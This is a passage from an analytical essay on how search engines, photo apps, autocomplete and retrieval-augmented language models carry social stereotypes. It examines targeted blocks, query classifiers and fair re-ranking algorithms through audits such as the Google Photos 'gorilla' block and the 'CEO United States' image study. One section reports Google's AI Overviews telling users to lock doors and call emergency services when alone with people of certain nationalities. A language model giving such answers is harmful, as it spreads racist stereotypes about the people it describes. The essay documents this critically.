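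Kim's team then built retrievers with different leanings and connected them to each language model. The lean of the answers increased linearly with that of the retriever, at a different rate for each model. A neutral retriever generally did not produce neutral answers, because the language model's own lean remained. To balance the answers, the retriever usually had to favour women. Testing and correcting only the retriever would therefore have left some of the association in the finished product.

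Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, found a much stronger effect from the documents. Their questions described a situation without enough information to answer, such as a man and a woman arriving late for a meeting, followed by "Who was the secretary?" The right response is "unknown". The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones. Here are the gender results for four of the 16 models, with ten retrieved documents per question:

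| Model | No documents | Stereotyped documents | Mixed documents | Counter-stereotyped documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias scores of all 16 models, including those that had shown almost no bias on their own. The effect was much smaller when the question contained enough information to answer it. BM25, which matches words, retrieved a smaller share of stereotyped documents (46 percent) than two embedding-based retrievers (49 and 59 percent), but GPT-3.5's answers were most biased with BM25.

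The two studies differ mainly in the documents they searched. Kim's team used ordinary text from Wikipedia, and retrieval changed little. Zhang's team used 64,142 sentences from datasets built to express stereotypes or their opposites, such as "women don't know how to drive". That is close to a worst case, and it shows how much documents can influence a model when they all express the same view. The effect of an ordinary web search should fall between the two, and closer to the worst case for identity terms that attract hostile pages.

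Both experiments took place in the laboratory. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, note that audits of live AI search have mostly examined the choice of sources, factual accuracy, citations and exposure. They sent 10,000 questions, three times each, to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature. They did not test identity terms, but they found that answers to the same question varied, mainly because the system retrieved different posts each time. The system also strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, so past votes can affect which comments the language model receives. An auditor looking for stereotypes in such a product would need to repeat every query and save the sources with the answers, since a stereotype may disappear on the second attempt only because the system retrieved different posts.

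## Correcting a single query, label or suggestion

A company whose search results are in the news usually wants the offensive ones gone at once, but removing an association from a trained model can take a long time. Engineers can instead demote a page, block a term or suppress a suggestion, which changes what users see without changing the model.

### What quick corrections leave in place

Demoting a page means lowering its score or moving it down the finished list. In the hypothetical engine with four signals, a stereotyped page scored 0.725 for an identity term and a neutral page scored 0.55. An engineer could subtract 0.2 from the stereotyped page's score whenever someone typed that term, which would put the neutral page ahead of it without changing any of the four signals. If a second stereotyped page had been scoring 0.6, it would now come first. The original page could also still come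 first for any wording the rule did not cover.

Blocking a term stops a system from answering a query that contains it or from displaying it as a label. An image classifier scores each possible label for a photograph, and the app that uses it displays the label with the highest score. Suppose a classifier misreads a photograph of a person and gives "gorilla" 0.5, "chimpanzee" 0.3 and "person" 0.2. If engineers block only "gorilla", the app will display "chimpanzee", which is just as offensive. If they block both, it will display "person". Neither block changes the scores, so another product that uses the classifier without a block would still display "gorilla".

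Suppressing a suggestion removes it from autocomplete, the list of predicted queries that appears as someone types. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) quotes Google's policy of removing the offending prediction and often using pattern matching to catch close variations. Anyone who types the full query still gets the same results. Suppression might weaken an association indirectly, because fewer people will run a search that isn't suggested to them, and the engine will then record fewer clicks on its results.

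Blocking and suppression also make a correction harder to check, because an empty list looks the same whether the model has lost the association or the company has hidden it.

### Results for "black girls"

Some, but not all, of the results that Noble recorded for "black girls" in September 2011 were pornographic. In The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*, Noble wrote that the first page also included a band of white British men called Black Girls. Only one of the ten results led to an organisation that supports Black girls, Black Girls Rock!, and the advertisements beside the results were sexually explicit.

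Noble criticised the results in the feminist magazine Bitch in spring 2012 and kept repeating the search at least once a month. According to the book excerpt in Time, the results changed about five months after the article, though Noble did not claim that the article caused the change. The first improvement was partial, because when Noble wrote for The Root, the top result was blackgirlsareeasy.com, which was not pornographic but played on stereotypes of Black women. In MIT Technology Review's *Bias already exists in search engine results* (2018), Noble said that pornography was no longer on the first page and called this "a quiet improvement". By 2020 the search returned nonprofit groups such as Black Girls Code, according to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies.

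Results for other groups did not improve in the same way. In both The Root and MIT Technology Review, Noble described search results for Asian and Latina girls as still sexualised.

Google made no official statement about the change. After Noble's book came out in 2018, Google spokeswoman Lara Levin told the conservative news site Campus Reform that many of the book's examples had already disappeared by the time it was published and that "we have not manually fixed anything in response" (*Prof claims Google search algorithms 'privilege whiteness'*). Her reply does not show whether Google had made a targeted correction, because she was talking about responses to the book and the results had changed in 2012. She also ruled out only manual fixes, so Google could have adjusted an automatic system with such queries in mind.

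Google may also have reduced pornography for all queries without a sexual word. But then results for Asian and Latina girls should have improved too, unless the engine had fewer other pages to promote for those searches. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that pornography companies had probably been more effective than other publishers at creating content for Google to associate with "Black girls". New pages could also have displaced the pornographic ones without any action by Google, just as Wikipedia's article overtook Jew Watch.

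The difference between the groups makes it somewhat more likely that the correction was targeted than broad. But the evidence is one researcher's observations, and Noble's accounts don't include month-by-month counts that would show whether results for Asian and Latina girls had improved slightly.

Publicity can also change results by itself. The excerpt in Time recounts how Kabir Ali, a teenager in Virginia, posted a video in June 2016 showing that an image search for "three black teenagers" returned mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. After the video went viral, another user showed that the search for white teenagers now returned a picture of a white teenager as a criminal, and that the search for Black teenagers returned more wholesome pictures. Noble attributed this to a tweak by Google. But news stories about the video would have contained both phrases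 and probably both sets of pictures, so they could have matched either query without any tweak.

### The same phrase in an advertising tool

Google's Keyword Planner suggests search terms for advertisers to target. In July 2020, eight years after the search results had begun to improve, The Markup entered "Black girls" and received 435 suggestions. Google's filter flagged 203 of them, or 47 percent, as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same ethnicities, were pornographic too. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions.

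Google spokeswoman Suzanne Blackburn said that the company's filters had not worked as intended and that it had removed the terms. Soon after The Markup asked for comment, the tool apparently stopped returning suggestions for any combination of a race or ethnicity with "boys" or "girls". This treated the groups equally but also removed the harmless suggestions. The block did not help with a problem The Markup had pointed out, that the shortage of harmless suggestions made it harder for businesses to reach young people of colour with other products.

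Google did not explain why the terms for white children had returned nothing. If it had already blocked them, the disparity came at least partly from an incomplete list of blocked terms, not only from what the tool had learned about each group. A targeted correction can create this kind of inequality when a company applies it to one group and overlooks the rest.

The Keyword Planner finding is good evidence that an association can persist in one product for years after it has faded from another. It is weaker evidence that a correction to search failed, because Google's advertising system used a different algorithm from its search results, as Noble noted in The Root. The association may have entered the tool independently, through advertisers' purchases or users' searches. In that case, even a thorough repair of the search ranking would not have removed it from the tool.

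### Google Photos and "gorilla"

In 2015 software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts and searches people's own pictures, had labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". The label repeated an old racist insult, although "gorilla" is not itself an identity term. Google apologised, stopped using the label and promised longer-term fixes.

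Two former Google employees gave a likely cause in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They said the pictures Google used to train the system included too few Black people, and that too few employees had tested the feature before its release for the company to notice the problem.

For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), journalists searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles easily but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. The app could still find capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

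The New York Times ran a smaller test with 44 images in 2023. By then, more primates had disappeared:

| Search term | Wired's test, 2018 | The New York Times' test, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |

Google spokesman Michael Marconi said the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, so the block had probably widened. Without his statement, a missing baboon could have been an ordinary recognition error, since there were only 44 images. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, but it returned a picture of Gorilla Tape because it could read the word on the product. If Apple had blocked gorillas, the block applied to what the software recognised by sight but not to text it read.

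Blocking the word left the pictures searchable in other ways. When Wired uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas, some of them turned up in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". In 2023 Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a picture, did not label a gorilla but matched it with photographs of other gorillas, so the software behind Lens could evidently still recognize them.

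None of these tests shows whether the model in Google Photos would still mistake a Black person for a gorilla. Marconi said that Google had improved its technology with more diverse images, but outsiders cannot check the result because the block hides both correct and incorrect uses of the label. Google could run the unblocked model on a large set of portraits and publish the error rate for each skin tone.

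A person familiar with the matter told The New York Times that Google's Nest security camera had made a similar error during internal testing years after the Photos incident, mistaking some Black people for animals. Google corrected this before release. The camera may not have used the same model as Photos, but blocking a word in one product would not have fixed a lack of Black faces in the training pictures for another.

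Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident and co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, supported removing the label "at least for a while", arguing that few people need to find gorillas and a single mistake does serious harm. The scale of the service supports this view. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each had 100 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce 50 offensive labels. The computer scientist Vicente Ordóñez thought solving the problem was important because people need to trust the same kind of software in other situations.

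Mitchell's argument is persuasive for an animal label in a photo app. It would be much weaker for an identity term, because blocking "black girls" in a search engine would also hide the organisations, news and pictures that Black girls might be looking for. When Wired used the photo app to search more than 10,000 photographs of faces for "black man" and "black woman", the app returned black-and-white pictures of people of the right gender, whatever their race. Google may have restricted searches by race, or the software may have treated "black" as a colour.

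It is unclear whether the block is still in place in 2026. The Museum of Failure's exhibit text *Google PHOTOS* states that it was still in place nearly a decade later, but does not describe a test. The results from 2023 may no longer apply, because the app has since changed. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* describes an experimental search feature that uses the company's Gemini models to help with complex requests.

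Google Photos was apparently still blocking some search words in August 2026. In Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user reported that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" failed in both Ask Photos and the older search, while "hemp" brought up the same kind of pictures, a familiar weakness of blocking by word. This doesn't show whether a search for "gorilla" works, and nobody appears to have published a test of that in 2026.

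### Suggestions about social groups

Autocomplete suggestions let researchers compare targeted corrections across many groups at once. For *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023), Leidinger and Rogers collected suggestions from Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for unfinished questions of the form "Why are [group] so". They found heavy moderation of suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups, and communities or peoples, and much less of those about age and gender. Google and DuckDuckGo moderated far more than Yahoo.

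Workshop slides from the same work, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023), show that the two stricter engines still suggested, for example, that women were "controlling" and men "shallow". Yahoo allowed stereotypes in most categories, including the suggestion that Jews were "cheap".

The coverage may be uneven because Google focused on the groups that had attracted the most criticism. *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (Ha, Kong and Jhaver, 2024) cites a 2013 study by Baker and Potts that found more negative stereotypes in Google's suggestions about Muslim, Jewish, gay and Black people. Ten years later, religion, sexual orientation and peoples were among the most heavily moderated categories. But Google may also have considered those stereotypes more harmful than ones about age or gender.

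A correction may also depend on how a query is worded. Noble's book recorded "vote" and "work" among the completions of "women should not", and Campus Reform reported that these completions were gone by the time it covered the book. The later audit still found negative completions for "Why are women so". Nobody tested both phrasings at both times, so it is not certain that Google fixed one and left the other, but repairs tied to particular phrases would produce this pattern.

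In November 2023, Liu and colleagues used the same question to compare Google with Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, for 146 groups. They treated a missing suggestion as a possible sign of moderation. They also counted suggestions that changed the question or the group, such as turning "Why are schoolgirls so" into "Why are teenagers so depressed?"

| | Google | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation groups with no suggestions | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
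| Nationalities with no suggestions | About half of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Suggestions that changed the question or group | 389 of 734 (53%) | 685 of 1,659 (41%) |

Neither measure proves that a company intervened. Baidu returned nothing for "boomers" and "hipsters", probably because few people in China search for those terms. A changed question may likewise reflect what users usually type. Google returned no suggestions for any of the seven sexual orientation groups, which is much harder to explain without moderation, since "gay people" and "lesbians" are common terms in English.

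Among the suggestions that kept the original question and group, more than half were negative in every category on both engines, except nationality on Google. Age and gender had the highest rates of negative suggestions, which fits Leidinger and Rogers' earlier finding that these categories were moderated more lightly. For example, Google suggested "emotional" and "materialistic" for "females", and "soft" and "lonely" for "millennials". Suppression can also be narrow. Google suggested nothing for "Asian kids" but suggested "strict" and "controlling" for "Asian parents".

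These figures probably overstate how negative autocomplete is in general. People tend to ask "Why are they so" when they have a complaint, so the phrasing tends to produce negative suggestions about any group. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each suggestion was negative, and acknowledged that it might make mistakes with Chinese text. Running the same question on things that have no social stereotypes, such as "buses" or "printers", would give a baseline for how often the phrasing alone produces negative suggestions.

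In July and August 2023, Ha and colleagues examined search suggestions on YouTube, which Google owns. They entered 84 unfinished queries for each of four racial groups, such as "are Asian people" and "Black women can", from five US states on three occasions. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, 241 remained. These included lasting stereotypes about appearance, ability and behaviour, as well as expressions of resistance to racism.

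The team watched about ten videos for each suggestion to understand its meaning. "When an asian is kidnapped", for example, came from comedy by an Asian YouTuber. Removing every suggestion that sounds offensive could therefore also remove a group's own jokes and arguments.

In the YouTube audit, suggestions about race were plentiful in the same year that Google suggested nothing for about two-thirds of the peoples Liu and colleagues tested. This might mean that a correction to Google's suggestions had not been applied to YouTube, but the two studies used different questions, and YouTube's suggestions depend partly on its own videos and viewers. Entering identical queries on both services on the same day would be a fairer comparison.

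### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

By the time Feng and Shah examined image results for "CEO", the share of women had risen since 2013 and roughly matched US labour statistics, according to the University of Washington. Google had said it had fixed the problem. Feng and Shah wanted to know whether the improvement would hold if the query changed slightly.

They chose ten occupations that Kay's team had studied and searched for each one with and without "United States". They collected up to 200 images per query from Google, Baidu, the South Korean engine Naver and the Russian engine Yandex, more than 18,000 in total. To label gender, they tested five automatic tools against human judgements and kept the best, Amazon Rekognition. It did badly when it found faces in fewer than half of a query's images, so people labelled those sets.

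On Google, "CEO United States" returned almost all men, and "CEO UK" returned only men in the example the researchers printed. They also checked Bing for this occupation and found the same contrast. Across the four main engines, adding "United States" changed the share of women for many occupations, especially in the top 50 images.

Feng and Shah measured how far the gender mix of search results differed from US labour statistics by averaging the KL divergence at every depth of the list. "CEO United States" scored 0.172 on Google, slightly more than the 0.154 for one woman in ten results against a baseline of 30 percent women. "Software developer United States" had the largest gap (0.189), and "engineer United States" had the smallest (0.040).

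The researchers concluded that search engines had corrected individual queries without solving the underlying problem. Shah called this a "whack-a-mole" approach and argued for a systematic repair. The researchers proposed re-ranking methods to do this.

However, adding a country name can also change which images are relevant. Someone who types "CEO" may want a generic picture for a presentation, which stock-photo sites supply. "CEO United States" is a better match for articles about real people who run large American companies. Suppose that women are 30 percent of the people in stock photographs of chief executives and 8 percent of those in news photographs. If stock photographs make up 90 percent of the results for "CEO" and 20 percent of those for "CEO United States", and news photographs make up the rest, women's share will fall from about 28 percent to 12 percent. This would happen even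 if Google never made a special correction for "CEO".

Results from the other engines strengthen this objection. Adding "United States" also changed the gender balance on Baidu, Naver and Yandex, and Feng and Shah gave no specific evidence that those companies had corrected the occupations in question. If the balance can shift on an engine without a correction, a shift on Google is not enough to show that a correction there was superficial.

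The comparison between "CEO" and "chief executive officer" is better evidence for the researchers' view, because the two terms mean the same thing. The share of women in the results differed significantly between them. The difference was larger when both searches included "United States", and it shrank further down the list. A rule tied to the word "CEO" that mainly affected the top results would produce this pattern. But the difference could also arise because the full title may be more common in company biographies and the abbreviation in stock-photo captions, and it could shrink because two lists on the same subject tend to become more alike as they get longer.

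A better test would add words that should not affect who is relevant, such as "picture" or "photo". If "CEO photo" also returned mostly men, a correction tied to one phrase would explain the result better than relevance would. Researchers could also label each image as a stock photograph or a picture of a real executive, then compare the share of women within each type. If adding "United States" left that share unchanged within both types, a change in the mix of image types would explain the overall difference.

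The study shows convincingly that the improvement for "CEO" did not extend to a closely related query, which matters to users whatever the cause. Its evidence about what Google changed is much weaker. A correction limited to one query would explain the results, but so would a general improvement in the stock photographs available for "CEO".

### Warnings in AI answers

The same difficulty arose in August 2026 with answers written by a language model. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery about AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about people from India and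 several other countries.

According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), the same search about a British person produced advice to offer tea and discuss the weather. Google said the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. But "alone" was also in the search about the British person, so the nationality must also have affected the answer, unless the difference was due to chance.

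Answers about nationalities became neutral after the journalists contacted Google, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning. This supports Google's account of the trigger, since there is no obvious stereotype about people from Virginia Beach. It also suggests that the company corrected the answers about nationalities before dealing with the flag.

In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced a harmful answer about a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu, although other users reported problems with other religions and identities. A week after the first report, Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) described similar differences between nationalities. These differences would be evidence that an association remained after Google's correction only if the users had searched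 after it was made.

Mitra, who researches search systems, suggested that Google may choose at random among several possible answers, in addition to the usual variation between users, places and times. If so, a few neutral answers are weak evidence that a harmful one has been fixed. If a harmful answer appears in 30 percent of searches, three searches in a row will all look harmless about 34 percent of the time. A tester would need nine neutral answers to bring that chance below 5 percent, and more if Google stores an answer and shows it repeatedly.

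## Correcting whole classes of queries and re-ranking results

A search company can correct many queries at once by training software to recognise what users are looking for, then demoting unsuitable pages for every query of that type. Google has used this method against sexualised results. A company can also re-rank each list of results to bring the mix of people in it closer to a chosen baseline, as LinkedIn does with its lists of job candidates.

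### Classifying what a query seeks

A query classifier is a model that sorts queries into types. To reduce unwanted pornography, a search engine can use one to estimate whether a query seeks explicit content. If the query doesn't appear to, the engine can lower the scores of pages it estimates to be explicit. Google's *Helping families search safer online* describes such a rule, which applies even when SafeSearch is off.

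Google has not published the formula, but a simple version shows what can go wrong. Suppose an engine multiplies an explicit page's score by the estimated probability that the query seeks explicit content. For some identity term, an explicit page scores 0.8 and a neutral page scores 0.5. If the classifier estimates the probability at 0.9, the explicit page's score falls only to 0.72, and it stays first. If engineers retrain the classifier and the estimate drops to 0.2, the explicit page's score falls to 0.16, and the neutral page ranks first. The retraining may also improve results for hundreds of queries that nobody has complained about. But the classifier might still assign 0.9 to a longer query containing the same term, and a page that demeans a group without being explicit keeps its full score.

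Which queries count as seeking pornography is partly a policy choice. Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) tell paid raters to treat "girls", "wives", "gay people" and "cheerleaders" as queries that do not seek it, and to give pornographic pages the lowest rating for them. For an ambiguous query such as "breast", raters should assume that the user wants health or anatomy information, even if many users want pornography. Google thus deliberately overrides a preference that a system trained on clicks would learn. A pornographic page can get a high rating only when the request is clear, as in "cheerleader porn".

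### "Lesbienne"

In April 2019 Fanchon Mayaudon-Nehlig, a French communications consultant, began a campaign called SEO Lesbienne against Google's results for "lesbienne", which pornographic sites dominated. According to The Independent, her wife had said she was uncomfortable using the word in public. The campaign recruited specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of improving a page's rank, to try to change the results from outside Google.

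Metro Weekly's *Google changes its lesbian search algorithm to reduce porn results* (2019) recounts that in June the French technology site Numerama compared results for "lesbienne" with those for related words. Searches for "gay" and "trans" returned Wikipedia articles, news and blogs, and the English word "lesbian" also returned informative pages. Google's Pandu Nayak told Numerama that the results for "lesbienne" were "terrible". Nayak said Google had already dealt with "girl" and "teen" by favouring the non-pornographic meaning, and was developing algorithms for such problems "one after the other".

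By 18 July the results for "lesbienne" had changed. Goodwin reports in *Google Algo Update Removes Porn from Lesbian & More Search Results* that Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, confirmed an update in mid-July. The campaign's specialists may have helped by promoting other pages, but the update better explains such a sudden change. The Independent still warned in August that pornographic results might appear.

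A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the problem was specific to the French word, but also that the solution covered "entire classes of queries". Both statements can be true if the English word already had suitable results and the update demoted explicit pages for any query with an innocent meaning. The spokesperson confirmed that other innocent terms had returned explicit results, but Gizmodo's article includes no examples, so outsiders could not test how widely the correction applied.

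It is unclear why French was worse than English. Mayaudon-Nehlig pointed out that pornographic sites aimed at heterosexual men use "lesbienne" as a tag. Such sites presumably use "lesbian" the same way, so tags alone do not explain the difference. Google may have corrected the English word earlier, or there may have been more non-pornographic pages in English to promote.

### Sexualised results that are not explicit

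Two audits after the 2019 update found milder sexualised results. Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, combined 242 nationalities and other groups with seven words such as "women" and "boys". They ran the 1,694 queries on Google from servers in the United States and Ireland in July and August 2020. The first page for "Black girls" no longer had the sexualised results that Noble had described, but dating and "mail-order bride" sites appeared among the ordinary results for women of other groups, especially from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. More than 90 percent of the advertisements led to such sites. The problem was much smaller in ordinary results, where the advertisers' sites supplied at most 3 percent of the links.

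DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) used Google's own image-analysis software to count "racy" pictures, a category that includes skimpy clothing and provocative poses. The software flagged 41 of 100 images for "Brazilian women", compared with 4 percent for American women. It flagged only 9 for the same phrase in Portuguese, "mulheres brasileiras". Here the English query gave the worse results, the reverse of the pattern for "lesbienne". The software may have its own biases, although DW's journalists reviewed every picture it flagged.

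Neither audit shows that the 2019 update failed. A dating site or a picture of someone in a swimsuit is not pornography, so a classifier for explicit content could work perfectly and still leave both in the results. Google acknowledged to DW that its results reflected negative stereotypes and said it was working on "scalable solutions".

### Google's 30 percent figure

In March 2022 Google announced that it had reduced "unexpected shocking results" by 30 percent in a year. It had used the language model BERT to better judge whether users were looking for explicit content. Dave's Reuters report, *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'*, applied the figure to searches about ethnicity, sexual preference and gender. But in its own post, Google gave 30 percent as the overall reduction and said the change had been "especially effective" for those searches. If the post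 is right, the reduction for those searches was probably larger, but Google did not publish a separate number.

Google's examples of queries with new results included "la chef lesbienne" ("the lesbian chef"), "lesbienne bus" and "latina yoga instructor". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work for Google's responsible AI team, described the old results as "over-sexualized". Someone typing "lesbienne bus" might have wanted news of an attack on two women on a London night bus in June 2019. The examples suggest Google's 2019 correction improved results for "lesbienne" but left sexualised results for longer queries containing the word, probably until at least early 2021.

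"Teen" followed a similar pattern. In June 2019, Nayak cited it as a word Google had already dealt with. That year the actress Natalie Morales searched for "Latina teen" and found only pornography, while "teen" alone returned what she called "all the normal teenager stuff".

Together, these cases are good evidence that a correction on a live search engine can leave an association in place for longer queries. The evidence for "lesbienne" would be stronger if someone had saved the results for the longer queries in 2019 and 2020, because the update may have fixed them and they may have got worse later. Longer queries may be harder to correct because fewer pages match all their words, and Google noted in its post that people who publish explicit material sometimes label it with innocent terms. "College dorm room", another of the 2022 examples, contains no identity term.

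The 30 percent figure is little help in judging how much of the problem remains, because Google did not publish the queries, the starting rate or how it decided which results were unexpected. *Comment L'IA protège notre moteur de recherche*, the French version of the announcement, specifies that the proportion of unexpected explicit results fell by 30 percent. That could mean a fall from 10 percent of results to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.7 percent.

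An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose explicit pages make up 10 percent of the results for each of two groups that people search for equally often. If the share falls to 4 percent for one group and stays the same for the other, the overall reduction is 30 percent. The figure could also improve without any change in the results if a new classifier labeled a query as a request for explicit content, because explicit results for that query would no longer count as unexpected.

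Google does not appear to have published an update to its 2022 figure for searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation or gender. Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, reports that Google reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70 percent for a different class of queries, those that seek fake explicit pictures of named people. This suggests that correcting a whole class of queries can have a large effect, but this figure, like the one from 2022, comes from Google itself.

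### Re-ranking step by step

A query classifier can demote explicit pages, but it can't balance a page of ordinary photographs that mostly show men. Feng and Shah designed re-ranking methods to do this. Their fairness-greedy algorithm needs a list of images, a gender label for each one and a baseline:

1. Keep the first image where it is.
2. Calculate each gender's share of the images placed so far, and find the gender that is furthest below its baseline.
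3. Take the highest-ranked remaining image of that gender and put it in the next place. If none remain, use the other gender.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every image has a place.

Suppose the baseline is 30 percent women, and an engine returns ten images with women in fifth, eighth and tenth place. The algorithm would reorder them like this:

| New place | Women among images already placed | Gender below baseline | Image chosen, by original place |
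|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1 (man) |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | Women | 5 (woman) |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | Men | 2 (man) |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | Men | 3 (man) |
| 5 | 1 of 4 | Women | 8 (woman) |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | Men | 4 (man) |
| 7 | 2 of 6 | Men | 6 (man) |
| 8 | 2 of 7 | Women | 10 (woman) |
| 9 | 3 of 8 | Men | 7 (man) |
| 10 | 3 of 9 | Men | 9 (man) |

The algorithm moves the women to second, fifth and eighth place. It keeps the same ten images and preserves the order within each gender. The average KL divergence across the ten depths, in the version that stays finite when a group is missing, falls from 0.16 to 0.05. Nearly three quarters of the remaining divergence comes from the first place, which the algorithm never changes.

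### Random swaps and minimum numbers

Feng and Shah also tested two methods that need neither labels nor a baseline. The epsilon-greedy algorithm gives each image a fixed chance, ε, of swapping places with a random image below it. These swaps can break up or create a block of men at the top.

The relevance-aware algorithm protects the top of the list by making swaps less likely there. Each image has a weight of (1 − rank / list length) / log₂(rank + 1), and its chance of being swapped is ρ × (1 − weight), where ρ is an adjustable setting. In a list of 200 images with ρ at 0.6, the first image has a 0.3 percent chance of being swapped and the tenth has a 44 percent chance.

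They compared these methods with one by Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, which requires a minimum number of people from one under-represented group at every depth of the ranking. To set the minimum for a target share of 40 percent, the method uses a list filled at random as its benchmark, with each place having a 40 percent chance of going to someone from the group. Five places would include nobody from the group about 8 percent of the time. If the method rejects any result with a probability of 10 percent or less, the top five must include at least one member of the group, and the top nine at least two. The method then looks for the best-qualified list that meets every minimum. Because it applies the test at many depths, even a fair list would often fail somewhere by chance, so Zehlike's team also worked out how to adjust for the repeated tests.

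With a target of 30 percent, the original ten images would already pass FA*IR's test, because it doesn't require any women in the first six places and requires only one in the first ten. FA*IR prevents severe under-representation, while fairness-greedy tries to match the baseline at every depth.

### Results for occupations

Feng and Shah tested all the methods on the Google images from their audit, using the ten queries that included "United States". The table gives the average KL divergence from labour statistics for six of them, with random swapping at its strongest setting:

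| Occupation | Original | Fairness-greedy | FA*IR | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.6) | Relevance-aware (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.160 |
| Software developer | 0.189 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.156 | 0.184 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.114 |
| Primary school teacher | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Police officer | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
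| Engineer | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.052 |

Fairness-greedy lowered the measured bias for all ten occupations, and for "CEO United States" it did so by 88 percent. FA*IR roughly halved the measured bias for "CEO" but raised it for "police officer". The researchers list FA*IR's target share as 50 percent. If they used that target for every occupation, FA*IR would have pushed women well above their actual share of police officers, and the comparison would favour fairness-greedy.

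Epsilon-greedy, which swaps results at random, raised the score for six of the ten occupations at its strongest setting. It worked much better on an artificial list of 200 images with all 100 women in the bottom half, where it cut the score from 2.046 to about 0.10. FA*IR cut it to 0.142 and fairness-greedy to 0.020. Epsilon-greedy is therefore useful mainly when one group is heavily concentrated in part of the list.

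The fall from 0.172 to 0.021 mostly confirms that the algorithm works as intended, because it reorders images using the same labels and baseline that determine the score. The researchers did not report whether the new lists were less relevant or whether users liked them.

*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) quotes LinkedIn's report that re-ranking nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results without affecting its business metrics. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all users of its recruiting product. Like Google's 30 percent, this is the company's own figure, but it is some evidence that re-ranking can work at scale in a live service.

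### What re-ranking depends on

Fairness-greedy needs correct labels. Suppose a classifier mislabels the woman in fifth place in the ten-image example as a man. The algorithm would move the other two women up to second and fifth place and put her seventh, two places lower than before the correction. Ghosh and colleagues tested one of LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms with simulations and three real datasets, using the error rates of five programs that guess race or gender. The errors often left the rankings much closer to the original unfair order than to the best achievable one. In some cases, they disadvantaged groups that had not been disadvantaged before. The researchers recommend against re-ranking with guessed labels unless the guesses are extremely accurate. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) showed in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* that someone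 who deliberately alters images can also mislead a fair re-ranker.

The list must also contain enough suitable items. If only 12 of 200 images show women and the baseline is 30 percent, the algorithm can match the baseline in the first 40 places, but the other 160 will all show men. A shortage of one gender may explain why fairness-greedy improved "primary school teacher" so little. The results for "CEO UK" were all male, so reordering them would not have helped, and the engine would have had to retrieve different images.

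Someone also has to choose the baseline and name the groups in advance. A re-ranker that adjusts only for gender can return a list in which all the women are young and white. Adjusting for race and gender separately may not be enough either, because a list of five Black men and five white women is balanced on both but contains no Black women. Ghosh's team therefore measured fairness for combinations of groups, which requires more labels and more images of each combination.

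Balancing results by gender can even make a stereotype more prominent. If the highest-ranked women in results for "construction worker" were the sexualised caricatures that Kay's team found, fairness-greedy would move them up.

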